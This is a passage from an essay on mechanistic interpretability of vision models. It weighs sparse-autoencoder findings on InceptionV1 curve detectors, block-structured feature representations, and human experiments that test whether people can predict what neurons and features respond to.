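Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. She trained SAEs on the first five layers that the Circuits researchers had described, with eight times as many features as neurons in 3a and 3b. For 3b she used only the branch with five-by-five filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn arcs at orientations that no neuron covered, filling several gaps in the curve family. The network had apparently been detecting these curves with combinations of neurons that nobody had examined.

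Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: one for each curve, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher penalty. As the penalty rose, the double feature grew weaker and the single ones stronger. This fits her suspicion, but a higher penalty also changes which solutions training produces, so the trend is not independent evidence about the network. The less famous neuron 3b:376 may be a more telling example. It responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, and the SAE separated a general boundary detector from one specific to fur.

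Gorton offers these cases as examples, not as a systematic survey. She first trained SAEs on single branches of a block because she expected each feature to stay within one branch, but SAEs trained on all of 3b found many features spread across several. An SAE trained on only one branch will therefore miss part of what the block represents. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, with up to about 80% of a feature's weight in the five-by-five branch, so curves are an unusually easy case even for this method.

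Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to blocks 4a to 4e and trained SAEs on whole blocks. Instead of using a penalty, his SAEs keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. In 4d, neurons in the five-by-five branch typically supply between 40% and 60% of a feature for an animal part, and other branches supply the rest. Color features rely more on the one-by-one branch. He also traced a path from features in 4b for animals facing left or right, through a feature in 4c for animal faces, to features in 4d for white fur and dog legs. The path resembles the left and right pathways that the Circuits researchers found for dog heads, though Bozoukov shows only a few examples and linked the features partly by similarity. If he is right, someone who studies single neurons in these blocks sees only part of most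 features.

SAE features call for caution because SAEs produce tidy-looking features from almost anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, automated scores for how well a description predicts a feature's activity were similar to those for trained models. The features from random networks were simpler, and often responded to a single word or word fragment, but the scores didn't reflect this. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, found that SAEs that reconstruct activations accurately from few features often fail to separate meanings. Gorton's curve detectors are better supported than most SAE features, because drawn arcs test them directly and the neurons around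 them are well understood. The only evidence for her other features is optimized images and dataset examples, and she did not run the method on an untrained InceptionV1 for comparison.

### Is a curve one direction or several?

An SAE's formula allows it to return only single directions. If the network represents curves as a continuous range of orientations, the SAE splits that range into slices and returns each one as a separate feature. Thomas Fel and colleagues argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that this happened to the curve detectors. Their alternative method groups directions into blocks and selects a few whole blocks for each position in the image. All the directions in a selected block can be active at once, in any proportions. The size of a block's contribution indicates how strongly a feature is present, and its position within the block indicates which version of the feature it is.

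The block that covers every curve orientation in InceptionV1 has 16 directions. To see how it encodes the orientation θ, Fel and colleagues turned a curve through a full circle and split the block's contribution m(θ) into waves, known as Fourier modes:

m(θ) = Σₖ [cₖ cos(kθ) + sₖ sin(kθ)]

Here cₖ and sₖ are fixed directions, so each mode normally takes up two dimensions. The first mode repeats every 360 degrees and accounts for 59% of the variance. The second repeats every 180 degrees and accounts for 18%, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12%. Together they account for 89% of the variance and take up about six dimensions.

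The second mode suggests another interpretation of some double-curve neurons. The Circuits researchers had noticed families of curve neurons whose responses repeat after half a turn, and Fel and colleagues think these neurons respond to the second mode. If the two orientations that 3b:359 responds to are roughly half a turn apart, the same could be true of it. Gorton's SAE would then have split one continuous feature rather than separated a mixture. Fel and colleagues did not test 3b:359.

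Any pattern on a circle can be written as a sum of waves, so the researchers checked whether the higher modes might be an artifact. They kept the first mode, replaced everything else in the input with random noise of equal strength, and passed it through the same block. The second and third modes then carried about 0.04% of the variance each, compared with 18% and 12% in the real data. This rules out noise, but not the older picture of a ring of separate detectors, each with a bell-shaped response around its own orientation. Such a ring would also produce higher modes, and narrower bells would produce more of them. The modes are therefore consistent with both a continuous feature and a well-spaced family of neurons.

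The choice between these descriptions therefore depends partly on which is more compact. On DINOv3, a much newer vision model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four directions describe the activations in fewer bits than single directions do, and that the average block uses about three dimensions. For the curves in InceptionV1, the argument is simpler, because one block replaces a whole family of SAE features.

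This is compatible with a weak form of the claim that features are directions. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it responds to the curve block along some direction, and 3b:379 is still a direction that responds to curves of a certain orientation. The stronger claim, that directions are the *fundamental* unit, looks doubtful for curves, the feature the essay used to introduce it. The essay treats a feature as one number per image, but a curve in this block needs several. The number of curve detectors would then depend on how finely a researcher's method divides the circle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) likewise notes that meaningful features sometimes have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, although methods that look for sparse directions can still find local structure in them. Fel and colleagues argue that researchers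 should choose the unit to suit the geometry they find. They don't propose the block as the new universal unit, and they expect it to fit language and video poorly.

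## Can people tell what a typical neuron or feature responds to?

Olah and colleagues also claimed that the typical neuron or direction is understandable, whichever of the two is the right unit. The curve detectors can't show whether this is true, because the team chose them partly for being easy to study. The broadest evidence from the Circuits project is a catalogue of InceptionV1's first five layers, up to block 3b, which contain 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the network.

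The catalogue grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on every neuron. He and his colleagues looked at optimized images, photographs and weights, then sorted the neurons into families such as line detectors, small circle detectors and fur detectors. They call the families ad hoc and suspect that some are real groupings, but many others are categories of convenience or ones they have little confidence in. A few neurons were the subject of whole articles, while many got only a few minutes of attention, so the essay's "thousands of hours" are weak evidence of how well anyone understood a typical neuron.

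Some neurons did not fit into any family. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item on the catalogue, 85% of the first layer belongs to two families, which detect edges and contrasting colors. That leaves about ten of its 64 neurons uncategorized. Block 3b has over a dozen families, but the team also found many of its neurons hard to describe. Some of these seem to be an early step toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. *Curve detectors*, by the same group, acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful.

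*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) provides a partial check on the families in the first two layers. The researchers used the families to predict which properties the layers should be tuned to, such as the angle and frequency of stripes. They then applied independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding independent directions, and found every property they had predicted. They made no predictions for the uncategorized neurons.

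In higher layers, the labels are harder to check. An automatic labeling method matched neuron 3b:372 most closely with cats, while the Circuits team thinks it detects whiskers that point left. The team may well be right, but it was judging its own labels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead used 16 students with no special knowledge of the field as raters, which reduces that bias. But raters can still think they understand a neuron when they don't. A better test is whether people can predict how a neuron will respond to an image they haven't seen.

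### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly, without having to name the feature.

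In the first experiment, ten people who knew this type of network judged 45 neurons from all nine blocks. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were optimized images. With no examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 neurons, participants chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with optimized images. The 13 participants with no expertise did about as well as the experts.

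Borowski and colleagues drew 36 of the 45 neurons in the first experiment at random, so it is much better evidence about typical neurons than a gallery of good examples. They picked the other nine for looking easy to interpret, mostly from a selection in Olah's 2017 article. People did slightly better on the handpicked neurons, but the difference was not statistically significant. With nine handpicked neurons and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, a score of 92% makes it unlikely that the published examples were rare exceptions in a network of neurons that people mostly can't interpret.

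Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 neurons in nine models and collected 76,000 usable answers from online workers. People scored about 80% with photographs on all of the models, and no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The researchers had some reason to expect improvement, because a larger network has room for more features without superposition, so each of its neurons should be more likely to respond to a single feature. People did somewhat worse on the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, although ConvNeXt has 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet. The Circuits team's results come from an old network, so they may slightly overstate how interpretable newer ones are.

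### What a correct choice shows

The choice is easy by design. Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activated each neuron. One of the two test photographs came from roughly the top 110 and the other from the bottom 20. A correct choice shows that the neuron's strongest images share something visible that its weakest images lack, but not that the participant knows which property matters. Someone can tell a dog's face from a bookshelf without knowing whether the neuron responds to fur, eyes or whole heads. Borowski and colleagues were themselves often surprised that people had found the right image.

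A polysemantic neuron could also pass this test. If the examples for 4e:55 included both cats and cars, a participant could match a new photograph of either one and get a perfect score.

The weak examples, which make up half of the total, have a further problem. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU, so the weakest images are those with the most negative values. The ReLU then sets all negative values to zero, so the differences between them never reach the next layer.

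Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme test photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a neuron's activations, and kept the same examples. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron strongly, since only about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs activate it more. But accuracy already fell sharply at the 99th percentile when the examples were photographs, and it fell close to chance when they were optimized images. Neurons that people had found easy in the original test did not reliably stay easy.

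This experiment used two ResNet-50 models, one trained on ImageNet and one trained to match images with captions. It did not include GoogLeNet, so we can only infer that people would do equally badly there. Cammarata's labels for 3b:379 are consistent with that inference, since they matched the neuron well only when it fired strongly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports a similar decline in an automated version of the test that replaces the participant with a measure of image similarity. Directions found by grouping similar activations were more predictable than single neurons at every level of difficulty, which fits the essay's preference for directions, but accuracy still fell as difficulty increased.

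One objection to the harder test is that a photograph that moderately activates the neuron may do so for a different reason than the examples do, in which case the examples can't help. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate groups in the activations and found one smooth peak, but overlapping groups can also produce a single peak, so there could still be several causes. That would excuse the participants' mistakes, but a person who knows only the reason for the strongest activations still doesn't understand most of what the neuron does.

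Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another way that participants can choose the right photograph without understanding the feature. If all the weak examples show corn and one of the test photographs does too, a participant can choose the other one by elimination. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry little or no information about the feature. People should then have scored 50%, but 62 people scored 60.0% on neurons from a ResNet-50, and 46 people scored 53.6% on neurons from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

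In the original test, these two models had scored 83% and 80%. The raw scores therefore overstate understanding, and by different amounts for different models. The transformer scores roughly 27 points above its own baseline and the ResNet roughly 23, which reverses their order. This weakens any ranking by Zimmermann and colleagues that rests on small differences in score, including GoogLeNet's narrow lead over the newest models.

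Elimination doesn't explain most of the result, however. In one condition of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single strong photograph and no weak ones to use for elimination. Participants still scored 73% on InceptionV1, which is well below 92% but clearly better than guessing.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that are harder to answer by elimination. They also studied sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, because these features should be less likely to mix meanings. They tested six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, with or without captions, and serve as a basis for many tasks.

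The researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model and selected the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw an optimized image of a feature and nine photographs that activated it, with heatmaps showing where it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

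The score for a click, called localizability, depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with lower values than the one the participant clicked on, and p_μ the share with values below the map's average. The score s is then

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel that is hotter than 85% of the map scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, where p_μ is the share of pixels below average. That is 0.40 in this example, and it varies somewhat from map to map. A more practical worry is that people may simply click on the main object, which would often score well because features that matter for classifying an object tend to lie on it.

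The descriptions get two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures how well a description matches the image regions where the feature is most active, according to a separate model that compares text with images. A description of an unrelated feature would score about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives medians for the first three measures, with localizability multiplied by 100, and averages for confidence.

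| Model | Type | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

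People learned something about these features, since they usually clicked in the right area. But all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement. This casts doubt on any claim that rests on a researcher's sense of having understood a neuron, even after many hours of study.

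The size of the gap depends partly on the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind ViT-B, so the evidence that foundation models are harder to interpret is stronger for those two than for the others, at least when people have to point.

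Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlations with performance on classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labeled regions) were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, though none was statistically significant. Interpretability was much more clearly related to how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability. That makes sense, because a feature active in one small spot gives people something definite to look at.

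These results don't quite describe the *typical* feature either, because the researchers selected features for their importance to classification, and only from the end of each network. The features also depend on the autoencoder. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, only about half of the features in CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match, compared with 84% in DINOv2. This instability doesn't explain the gap between models, since counting only the matched features changed the localizability scores by at most 3.3 points. But it does make it less clear that each feature people described belongs to the network itself.

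### Measuring interpretability without people

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every neuron in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Researchers therefore often rely on automatic measures, such as how few features an autoencoder uses at once or how similar the images that activate a feature are.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared seven such measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder design, vision model and image collection. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. For example, autoencoders that used fewer features at once had directions that overlapped more, although the theory behind them requires both few active features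 and little overlap. The 27 combinations involve only three autoencoder designs, each with its own nearly constant level of sparsity, so this correlation mostly compares three designs and doesn't show whether the measures agree about individual features. But a researcher who wants the most interpretable autoencoder could choose a different one depending on the measure.

One measure comes closer to testing understanding because it requires predicting how active a feature is. A captioning model describes each patch of an image in words. A language model reads the captions from five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the activations, and proposes what the feature detects. It then uses that explanation to predict the activation of every patch in ten more images, five of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect.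 The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The captions lose visual detail, which may partly explain a low score.

Sixteen people tried a similar task on two features. Most correctly identified one as branches and the other as water, but they found it much harder to predict the activations, with average scores of 0.51 and 0.63.
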